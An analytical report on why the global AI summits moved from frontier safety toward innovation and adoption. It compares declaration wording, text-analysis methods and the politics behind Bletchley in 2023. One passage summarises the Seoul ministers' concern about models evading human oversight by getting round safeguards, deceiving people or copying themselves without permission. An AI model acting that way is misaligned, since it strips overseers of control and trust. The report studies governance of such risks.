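# Why the AI summits moved from frontier safety to innovation and impact

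## The four summits and the competing explanations

At the global AI summits, governments meet with AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups to discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates will host the one in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

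Britain called the first summit to find "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A little over two years later, in New Delhi, governments endorsed a declaration about access to AI, skills, energy efficiency and adoption that contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". This change can be called agenda drift, meaning that the share of a summit's texts and programme devoted to the dangers of frontier AI falls while the share devoted to growth, access and adoption rises.

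People who followed the summits disagree about the shift. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, attended all four. *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026) discusses them one by one, and in it Cuéllar calls the turn in Paris "a predictable and reasonable direction". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk who had expected Paris to respect what Bletchley started, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had "excised" the discussion of risk.

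### How a summit works

No treaty created the series and no permanent body runs it. It has no secretariat to keep records, handle logistics and check whether participants kept their promises from the previous summit. A government volunteers to host. The Swiss Federal Council, for instance, declared its interest and settled the financing before the New Delhi meeting, where the Swiss president made the announcement. The host then decides whom to invite, what to call the event and what to put on the programme.

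*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of this arrangement. Thirty researchers published the memo shortly before the Paris summit, after a workshop with organisers of the earlier ones, and they call the series an "improvised sequence of summits". Older forums have more formal arrangements for hosting. The G7 rotates its chair in a fixed order, the G20 has its previous, current and next hosts work together, and countries bid to hold the UN climate conferences. The AI summits have had only some informal overlap between hosts. Britain co-hosted Seoul, and India helped to organise Paris a year before hosting its own summit.

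Velasco and colleagues think this looseness helped bring in heads of government, because a leader who can fit a summit to national priorities will spend political capital on it. It also made the summits inconsistent from one to the next. The memo also warned that later hosts might know less about the safety of advanced AI than the first hosts, who knew a good deal about it. It proposed splitting the summit into two tracks. A core group of leading AI countries would set a standing agenda on advanced AI, and the host would be free to run a second, broader track as it liked.

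Preparations for Geneva look more like the old pattern. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027*, the Swiss government picked two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that the government also decided to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of state. Members of the Swiss parliament's lower house from all six parliamentary groups have since asked the government, which makes the decision as host, to put global AI risks at the centre instead.

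Each summit produces at least one text that governments endorse. The titles vary (declaration, statement), but this report calls them all "summit declarations". None is binding, so a state that endorses one and then ignores it breaks no law, and no one inspects compliance. The New Delhi drafters took particular care to make this clear, using the word "voluntary" under each of the declaration's seven thematic headings. Governments still argue over the wording and sometimes refuse to sign, so a declaration is decent evidence of what a group of states was willing to endorse. It is weaker evidence of what happened at the summit as a whole, which also includes sessions, side events, investment announcements and company pledges. These can change at a different pace from the text.

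| Date | Host | Official name | Main text | Endorsed by | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
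| | | | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries (press count) | No | Yes | No |
| 18–19 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

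The list of participants in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 29 entries, including the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. At Seoul, leaders met online on the first day and adopted one text, and ministers adopted another on the second. The signatory count for the ministers' text comes from the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris figure comes from The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

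The count of New Delhi endorsers rose over several days. The declaration came out late on the Saturday after the meeting, when Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the number at 88 countries and organisations. An Indian embassy's copy of the text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89, including the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, which relies on the Indian government's press bureau, lists 91. Late endorsements probably account for the difference, which matters little. The three columns on the right matter more because they show that Bletchley and New Delhi are the only summits whose text the United States, China and Britain all endorsed.

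### Frontier AI and other harms

The governments at Bletchley defined the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included narrow systems, built for one kind of task, whose abilities could cause comparable harm. Because the definition is relative, it covers models that do not exist yet, and a model that belonged to the frontier in November 2023 has since dropped out of it. Velasco and colleagues use "advanced AI" for nearly the same thing.

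That part of the Bletchley text dealt mainly with two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, is the danger that a capable model might help someone mount an attack they could not otherwise carry out. Loss of control is the danger that a system acts against the intentions of the people who run it. The governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Frontier safety is the work of finding and limiting such harms, for example by testing models before release or studying how they behave when safeguards fail. Several countries set up AI safety institutes to do this work, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers said they would help identify severe-risk thresholds, the levels of capability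 or risk above which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards.

Most harms from AI are more ordinary. A recruitment program that marks down women's applications or a welfare system that wrongly cuts off payments does damage today, using old and simple technology. The Bletchley Declaration covers these harms in separate paragraphs from frontier risks, under fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and accountability. The two categories overlap, since the declaration mentions disinformation in both, but the distinction matters for measuring how the summits' focus changed. A summit can turn from frontier harms to everyday ones, or from harms to benefits. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that discussion of current harms was muted in Paris as well.

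Existential-risk framing presents AI policy chiefly as protection against human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Its opponents call people who hold this view "doomers". It is narrower than frontier safety, since someone may want every new model tested for its usefulness to bioweapon makers and still think talk of extinction is silly.

### Seven explanations

Seven explanations for the drift are worth testing.

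- Changes of government. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. On this account the new leaders had other priorities and no attachment to a project that their predecessors had started.
- Industrial competition. Governments came to see AI as an industry in which they were falling behind. They reached for industrial policy (state money and rules meant to build up domestic computing power, models and their use) and for AI sovereignty, the ability to run and control AI on their own terms, and a summit became a place to attract investors.
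- A backlash against existential-risk framing. Critics thought warnings of extinction speculative, or a distraction from present harms, and the discredit spread to the rest of frontier safety. The opening address in Paris treated existential risk as something delegates could dismiss as science fiction.
- The DeepSeek shock. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a far lower cost, and this strengthened race framing, the habit of presenting AI as a contest between states in which caution means losing.
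- The host's own priorities. Since each host writes the programme, a new host is enough to produce a new agenda, and nothing global need have happened at all.
- A wider membership. A text that nearly ninety governments and organisations can endorse will contain less than one that suits eleven. Velasco and colleagues warned before Paris that near-universal participation could blur the focus and make agreement harder.
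- Bletchley as the exception. Diplomacy about technology normally concerns development, trade and access, and the later summits went back to it. What then needs explaining is 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh supplies part of the premise, though he regrets the result: he calls Bletchley unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that companies would succeed in building artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all mental work.

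These explanations do not exclude one another, and some help explain others. France's priorities as a host may have come from a fear of industrial decline. Cuéllar suggests something close to this when he says that the French wanted to show a Europe that was more than a regulator. In that case, "the host decided" is true but explains little without the reasons for the decision. The exception account could be true alongside any of the others, since an unusual moment may pass because a government fell or because interest ran out.

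### Three tests

The first test of each explanation is whether the supposed cause came before the change. The relevant date is when a name, theme or draft was fixed, which can be many months before the summit. At Bletchley, governments looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits". The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), dated 21 May 2024, already referred to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The word "safety" had therefore gone from the French title before the British election, the American election and DeepSeek's January release, so none of these can have caused the renaming. They could still have shaped the programme, the draft statement or a government's decision not to sign, each of which has to be dated separately.

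If a proposed cause is real, the agenda should also change with it from summit to summit, more where the cause is strong and less where it is weak or absent. The American column in the table shows that the same Trump administration refused the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi one, so an explanation based on the change of president has to account for both decisions. The number of endorsers can be tested as a cause in the same way, because it fell between Bletchley and Seoul before it rose again.

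Four summits is a very small sample for testing seven explanations, and comparing the summits can cast doubt on an explanation more easily than confirm it. Trump's inauguration and DeepSeek's release also fell within the same few weeks, just before the Paris summit, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

The last test is whether documents show the cause at work. The strongest evidence is a dated draft, an invitation list or an instruction to negotiators, particularly if its author did not expect it to become public. Reasons given in public are weaker evidence, because governments choose reasons that sound good. Britain said it did not sign the Paris text because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and attention to harder questions of national security, which may be true without being the whole explanation. Recollections are weaker still. Cuéllar was a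 well-placed witness, but his view of French motives is an impression he gave fourteen months after the event.

Documents can also separate explanations that the other two tests cannot. If a host's first draft already said little about frontier safety, the host chose that. If the draft was strong on safety and the final version weak, the negotiation weakened it, and the possible causes are the size of the membership or the demands of one powerful state. These drafts rarely become public except through leaks, so a lack of documents is only slight evidence against the membership explanation. It is stronger evidence against an explanation such as industrial competition, which governments had good reason to publicize.

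## How the declarations changed from Bletchley to Delhi

The four summits produced five main texts, each under 1,800 words. A reader can search all five in about an hour and measure how far governments moved away from frontier safety in what they were willing to endorse.

### Counting the words

The five texts compared are the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul leaders' declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration. The word counts exclude titles, section headings, paragraph numbers, footnotes and lists of signatories. Related words are counted together, so "safe" includes "safety" but not "safeguard", "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", "innovation" includes "innovative", and "inclusive" includes "inclusivity". Counts are given per 1,000 words because the texts differ in length, with one at 682 words and another at 1,771.

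The table gives the number of uses, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets.

| Text | Words | Safe, safety | Risk | Frontier | Innovation | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 15 (13.2) | 18 (15.9) | 8 (7.0) | 2 (1.8) | 6 (5.3) |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 682 | 12 (17.6) | 4 (5.9) | 2 (2.9) | 5 (7.3) | 5 (7.3) |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 1,771 | 25 (14.1) | 22 (12.4) | 13 (7.3) | 7 (4.0) | 6 (3.4) |
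| Paris, February 2025 | 793 | 6 (7.6) | 1 (1.3) | 0 | 3 (3.8) | 4 (5.0) |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (4.5) | 0 |

The choice of copy slightly changes the counts. Digital Watch's *The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* includes subheadings that no government endorsed, and counting them would add two uses of "risk" and one each of "safety" and "frontier". The Paris count uses the text that the French president's office issued on 11 February, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* put its length at 799 words, six more than counted here, a difference that would change no rate by more than 0.1. Including a section heading would raise the New Delhi declaration's uses of "innovation" from four to five.

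The French list of signatories has 58 country entries, the figure the press reported, but Estonia appears twice, so the correct number is 57. The New Delhi list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has grown to 92 entries, 90 of which are countries.

The Seoul leaders' text has the highest rate of "safe" and "safety" of the five, and its annex on cooperation in safety science contains 15 more uses that are not counted in the table. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes Seoul as an early sign of the later change because "innovation" joined the agenda there. That word was four times as frequent as at Bletchley, but it appeared with "safety" in a fixed phrase ("safety, innovation and inclusivity") and displaced only "risk". The leaders used "risk" much less often than the Bletchley governments had, though their ministers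 returned to it the next day.

The wording changed sharply at the Paris summit. The Seoul ministers' statement used "risk" 22 times and "frontier" 13 times, while the Paris statement used "risk" once and "frontier" not at all. "Safe" and "safety" appeared about half as often relative to length. A year later, the Delhi declaration used none of these words.

The word "innovation" did not replace the safety terms. Its rate in the Paris and New Delhi texts is about the same as in the ministers' statement at Seoul, and the differences are too small to be meaningful, since one more "innovation" in the Paris text would have lifted its rate above New Delhi's. References to adopting AI did increase, from one in the four earlier texts combined to six in the New Delhi text. "Voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text, or 11.2 times per 1,000 words, which is not far below the rate of "safe" and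 "safety" at Bletchley. It appears only once in the earlier texts, in Paris.

The New Delhi declaration also dropped words that had little to do with the frontier. "Inclusive" is gone, which is odd for a declaration that opens with welfare for all. "Human rights" appeared three times at Bletchley, once in one Seoul text and twice in the other, three times in Paris and not at all at New Delhi. "Privacy", "bias", "transparency", "accountability", "harm", "danger", "threat" and "misuse" are also missing. A government that thought frontier risks were exaggerated might still have wanted a text on discrimination or surveillance. The Paris statement goes some way in that direction, with its clauses on consumers, market concentration and gender equality, but the New Delhi text does not. The closest it comes to mentioning a drawback is AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, and perhaps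 the need to retrain workers.

### Reading the sentences

Ministers at Seoul were more specific about severe risk than governments had been at Bletchley, which is the main evidence against a steady decline in attention to it. The Bletchley governments had kept to broad categories such as misuse and loss of control. Six months later, ministers described models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by getting round their safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers used the word "severe" eight times. They accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations of such models, and hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit.

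| Text | On severe harm | Who studies or checks it | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by design or accident | An international network of research on frontier safety | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul leaders | Nothing beyond "the broad range of risks from AI" | AI safety institutes, and cooperation between them | The summit in France |
| Seoul ministers | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Safety institutes, with shared tests; outside evaluators | Proposals on thresholds before Paris |
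| Paris | Nothing | A planned UN scientific panel on AI; observatories for energy and jobs | Kigali and other meetings |
| New Delhi | Nothing; "potential security aspects" | A voluntary platform of shared tools and benchmarks | "continued cooperation" |

The share of each text devoted to safety also fell. The passages on frontier AI make up about 45% of the Bletchley declaration, though it has no headings and another reader would draw the boundaries differently. The safety section of the Seoul ministers' statement has 686 words, or 39% of the text. The Paris paragraph on "Trust and Safety" has 69 words, or 9%, and the New Delhi section on secure and trusted AI has 102, or 11%. Most of the drop came between Seoul and Paris, and the share rose slightly in New Delhi. The Paris and New Delhi passages take up similar shares of their texts but differ in content.

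"Safe" or "safety" still appears six times in the Paris statement. Two uses are in strings of adjectives ("ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy") and one is in a list of topics for global reflection. Another is in the name of the Bletchley summit, and a fifth is in praise for what the earlier summits did for cooperation on AI safety. The sixth is in a sentence that says the benefits of AI depend on advancing trust and safety, without explaining how. The word "risk" appears once, and the only risk named is to information integrity, roughly the danger that AI floods public debate with falsehoods. In the Bletchley declaration, disinformation had been one of the risks that frontier systems might amplify.

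A word count therefore makes the Paris text look better than it is. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer's *Leaked*, which had published a draft, that it was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Miotti is a campaigner, but the final wording on frontier risk gives little reason to dispute that judgement.

The one published comparison of word frequencies across the summit texts appeared after the Paris summit on eTrade for all, a trade-and-development website. It covers Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and found that "safety" and "risk" dominated the first two summits, while Paris emphasised "innovation", "governance" and the "public good". The article welcomes this change as clarity. It is right about the direction of the change but somewhat overstates the contrast, since the Paris statement uses "safe" or "safety" six times, "governance" and "public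 interest" five times each, and "innovation" three times.

In Paris, governments "noted" the companies' voluntary safety commitments, the same verb the leaders at Seoul had used on the day the commitments were announced. The article argues that in diplomatic language "noted" falls just short of ignoring them, but Paris did not downgrade the commitments by repeating the verb. It did drop the text around the verb, such as the Seoul leaders' sentence on the particular responsibility of companies that develop frontier AI.

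The New Delhi declaration dropped "safe" from the formula used at earlier summits. Leaders and ministers at Seoul, and then governments in Paris, had endorsed versions of "safe, secure and trustworthy". The New Delhi version is "secure, trustworthy and robust". Safety and security overlap, but security usually means protecting an AI system against attackers, theft and tampering, while safety also covers what the system does when nobody attacks it, including loss of control.

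One sentence in the New Delhi text appears to be adapted from one in the Bletchley text. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of actions against them, was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", replacing "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important". The similarity suggests that a drafter had the older text at hand, though no published draft proves it.

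Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that the platforms and playbooks in the Delhi declaration create no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. But India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that "Safety and trust are at the centre", according to Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI*. He may have meant the section on secure AI, or he may have been using "safety" loosely. The word does not appear in the text, which about ninety governments endorsed. Its absence is equally consistent with an objection during negotiations and with a draft that never contained it.

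Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text names the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Britain commissioned the report at Bletchley, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. Knott pointed out the omission in *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides for colleagues in New Zealand. The omission alone is less significant than it seems, because the Bletchley Declaration does not name the report either, and the leaders at Seoul mentioned it only in their annex. But the Seoul ministers had noted the interim edition, resolved to work on future ones, and looked forward to the final version ahead of the Paris summit. That version was ready in time, as the ministers had expected, but governments left it out of the Paris text.

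The New Delhi declaration mentioned neither the UN scientific panel on AI nor the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the Paris statement had referred to. The United Nations had set up the panel by then, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) called the omission of both "particularly striking". DFRLab, a research unit of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, blames fragmentation among parallel projects that developed in isolation from each other.

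The declarations also differ sharply in their verbs. At Bletchley, governments wrote "we resolve" four times, and three of those sentences concern frontier AI. The New Delhi signatories "take note" of an initiative six times and "recognize" two more. They made only two promises about their own conduct: to work towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity, and to remain committed to their shared aspirations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), and wanted states to build binding law on them.

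### Coding, topic models and scaling

Everything above rests on one reader's choice of words and passages. Researchers who study policy texts have more systematic methods, but each method has problems when applied to only five texts this short.

The count in the table is most similar to methods that use keyword lists. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a study of news coverage, sorts moral keywords into "caution" and "innovation". Its caution list contains "risk" and "safety" but also "security" and "trust". Exact matching against the New Delhi declaration finds three caution words, all of them "security" or "trust", and nine innovation words, including "empowerment" and "growth". If "security" is simply the new name for "safety", this result is a better measure than the zeros in the table.

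In hand-coding, a coder breaks a text into single commitments and records who promises what, how firmly, and by when. Ideally two people do this separately and then report how often they agreed, allowing for agreement by chance. Hand-coding would show differences that the count cannot, such as the one between the ministers' thresholds, which had a target date, and New Delhi's "continued cooperation", which has none. It is the method best suited to the summit texts, and two coders could finish them in a day. But the results would depend heavily on the code book, because someone has to decide, for instance, whether "take note of" counts as a commitment.

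In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) collected 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union. They considered computer methods but decided that the texts were too few and too varied in genre, length and language, so five texts are certainly too few for such methods. They instead read every document and coded its tone and its attention to development and to safety. Almost every government gave development a high priority. Where safety came up, it was mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or jobs, and rarely the dangers of increasingly capable systems.

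*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) used both hand coding and topic modelling to study 13 documents published between 2018 and 2025 by the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand and found 75 concepts. The team then ran a topic model, BERTopic, on each of the 13. BERTopic converts each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, groups sentences with similar meanings, and picks out the words that are frequent in one group and rare in the others. People still have to decide what each group is about. Two team members, one from law and one from computer science, agreed on 100 topic labels for the EU's documents and 58 for the rest, with 26 in common.

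Their collection includes no summit declarations, but they found that EU documents moved over these years from ethical principles towards enforcement, compliance and risk classification. The summit declarations were using the language of risk less while European law was using it more, so the summits' shift does not reflect a general trend among international bodies. However, the risks in the EU documents mostly concern products and fundamental rights, and less often frontier AI.

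A topic model would find few groups in the summit texts. The New Delhi declaration has 29 sentences, and BERTopic's standard settings require at least ten per topic, so it could produce two topics at most. Pooling all five texts would help a little, but the model would then tend to group sentences by document, because each set of drafters had its own stock phrases.

Scaling models ask a different question, namely where each text stands on a line, say from caution to growth. The best known is Wordfish, which the political scientists Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch developed to track the positions of German parties through their manifestos. It treats the number of times word *j* appears in text *i* as a random draw:

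$$y_{ij} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}), \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \exp(\alpha_i + \psi_j + \beta_j\,\omega_i)$$

Here α accounts for differences in text length, and ψ for some words being common everywhere. ω is the text's position on the line, and β measures how strongly a word distinguishes one end of the line from the other. A word like "the" should get a β near zero and a word like "frontier" a large one. The program estimates all these quantities together from the word counts alone. This is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which words matter.

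With five texts, each word's β is estimated from only five counts. For "frontier" these are 8, 2, 13, 0 and 0. For a word that occurs in only one text, such as New Delhi's "Chakras", β may have no finite best estimate. The model also assumes that words occur independently, but diplomats repeat whole phrases. At Seoul, "safety", "innovation" and "inclusivity" repeatedly appear together. The model places the texts along whichever difference between them is largest, which may not be political. Wordfish would treat "recognise" in the Bletchley text and "recognize" in the New Delhi text as different words, so the spelling would count as evidence of position. Since every host but Seoul has only one text, the model cannot separate a change of policy from a change of drafter.

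Larger collections of documents avoid some of these problems. Silva's *Decoding Global AI Governance* compared regulatory documents from more than 60 countries and found significant alignment with the EU's rules. But a larger collection does not settle whether countries mean the same thing by the same words. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped how American, European and Chinese documents use the language of AI governance. All three sets use the terms safety, risk and accountability, but the rules remain fundamentally different. Similarly, the United States and China both endorsed "safety" at Bletchley, but they may not have meant the same thing by it.

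### What a declaration leaves out

Much of what a summit achieves is not in its declaration. In its report to Parliament after Bletchley, the British government listed the review led by Bengio and the world's first AI Safety Institute alongside the declaration. Neither is in the declaration, although they were the two results of Bletchley that a later government could fund, rename or close.

Companies also made pledges at the summits, separate from the leaders' declarations. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), sixteen developers of frontier models promised at Seoul to have testers attack their systems to find weaknesses, to protect the files that contain a trained model, and to publish their plans for severe risks before the Paris summit. The safety results at Seoul were therefore larger than the leaders' text suggests, and the same may be true of New Delhi.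 Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes two voluntary commitments announced there as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The companies' pledges kept "frontier" in their title after governments had dropped it from theirs. The same report quotes Vaishnaw speaking of "collective solutions for mitigating risks", so risk was also discussed on stage.

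A summit's programme can cover broader or different topics than its declaration. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists five themes for Paris: public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier safety had to fit under trust in AI. The programme is more useful than the statement for dating France's decision to shift the focus, because organisers settle themes long before diplomats settle wording. Sessions on the margins of the summit, many of them run by universities and civil-society groups, continued to discuss risk.

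None of the five texts includes a sum of money, although investment was among the main business of the later summits. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris meeting to announce €109 billion for AI in France, according to the Deccan Herald article, and Fortune reported a "$200 billion boost" at New Delhi. Announcements like these mix new money with old plans, so their totals deserve suspicion, but they are better evidence of what the hosts wanted from their summits than anything the diplomats wrote. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) similarly describes the American message at New Delhi as a pitch for exporting chips, cloud services and models.

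## 2023: why frontier risk came first, and who objected

In March 2023 British ministers thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Their white paper promised rules only for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. Eight months later, at Bletchley, the same government got the United States, China and 26 other participants to endorse a warning about catastrophic harm from such models.

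### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace the change in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. They want a regulator for the most advanced models, so they have a stake in the story, but their account consists mostly of dated events. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became prime minister, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything larger for six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and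 nuclear war. It was signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely.

Those three company heads had met Sunak six days earlier, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). This official account lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed, a phrase that Panickssery (2023) highlighted in *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*. Ritchie and colleagues add that the company heads told Sunak Britain could lead an international summit. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, and it thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. The summit that Sunak announced in June 2023 focused instead on frontier risk.

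Sunak said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. In the same speech he said the three laboratories would give the government early or priority access to their models, and he spent much of the rest on tax, visas and why technology firms should choose Britain. He presented the £100 million taskforce as safety research, but ministers had set it up that spring to secure "sovereign capabilities" and the broad adoption of AI. They then put Hogarth in charge, turned it towards safety and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and at the summit it became the AI Safety Institute. British AI policy was therefore about growth before it was about frontier safety, which is one reason to treat Bletchley as the exception.

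Joe White, Sunak's technology envoy to the United States, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that the prime minister had picked existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7, which published a voluntary code for AI companies two days before the summit. By his account, frontier risk came first partly because nobody else had claimed it. Observers quoted in the same article thought Sunak, an unpopular leader facing an election, was seeking influence after Brexit. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, argued in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* that he deserved credit for attempting leadership in a field that mattered to the country. Sunak may also have been worried about the risk itself, as these motives are compatible.

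Sunak was more careful than the headlines. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society on 26 October, he read out the sentence on extinction, but told people not to lose sleep over it and said some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders had to act when the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He also promised not to "rush to regulate" and predicted that a reputation for safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. Meanwhile, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". They agreed to the word "catastrophic", in a sentence about the "potential" for such harm.

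Heads of laboratories, several famous scientists and the British government agreed on what a summit should be about but not on what to do, and other governments only partly agreed with them. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that dealt with bias and jobs as well as national security. According to one anonymous source in the ITPro Today article, Vice President Harris's office helped get civil-society leaders invited. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, said it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it".

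At the summit, participants discussed requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, with "gates" at certain levels of capability. They also discussed fitting an infallible off-switch to AI in critical infrastructure. The UK government recorded these as suggestions and left them for the next hosts, South Korea and France. Some countries and companies agreed on state-led testing of new models, but the agreement was not binding. Sunak, who had convened the summit, lost office eight months later.

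### Present harms, open models and access

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, campaigners and academics published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC, the federation of British unions), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data, coordinated it. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) gives the main passages. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event", too concerned with "remote" existential risks from systems built by the same companies that now wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of harm "in the here and now" included a worker sacked by an algorithm, a loan applicant judged by postcode, and police forces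 using discredited software to predict crime.

The signatories objected to the summit's focus on future risks and to its guest list. Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions had no proper representation and that AI's future shouldn't be left to "tech bros and politicians". Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group pointed out that automated decisions by British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias, which the government could have fixed without any other country's help. None of the signatories opposed work on future dangers, but they wanted present harms dealt with first, which they argued in the letter would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They also asked for an equal seat at the table for the communities most exposed to AI.

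In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P, a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, went further and objected to the concept of AI safety itself. Deepak P describes a hypothetical woman whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that track her sex or race. The software works as its makers intended and has not been hacked, so it is safe in two ordinary senses. She has still suffered discrimination, but she can't prove it, because the system gives no reasons and the safety debate had not produced a duty to give any. A company could then sell a discriminatory product as "safe AI". Britain's new institute did have bias and misinformation in its stated remit, but Deepak P argues that the official papers mention such things in their opening passages and do little about them in their plans.

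A second group of critics worried about the pace of progress and about open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Proposals for "frontier AI regulation" spread in 2023. Supporters argued that training the most capable models took so much computing power that governments could regulate only a handful of models and leave most companies alone. Ritchie and colleagues report the main criticisms, that such rules would centralise power and spend effort on speculative risks to national security. The rules could centralise power without anyone acting in bad faith, because compulsory testing costs about the same for rich and poor developers and so burdens the poor ones more. Developers also can't recall a published model or add safeguards to copies that others already hold. Participants at Bletchley debated open models without reaching agreement, and the chair noted that such models might be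 riskier but might also help innovation and openness about safety techniques.

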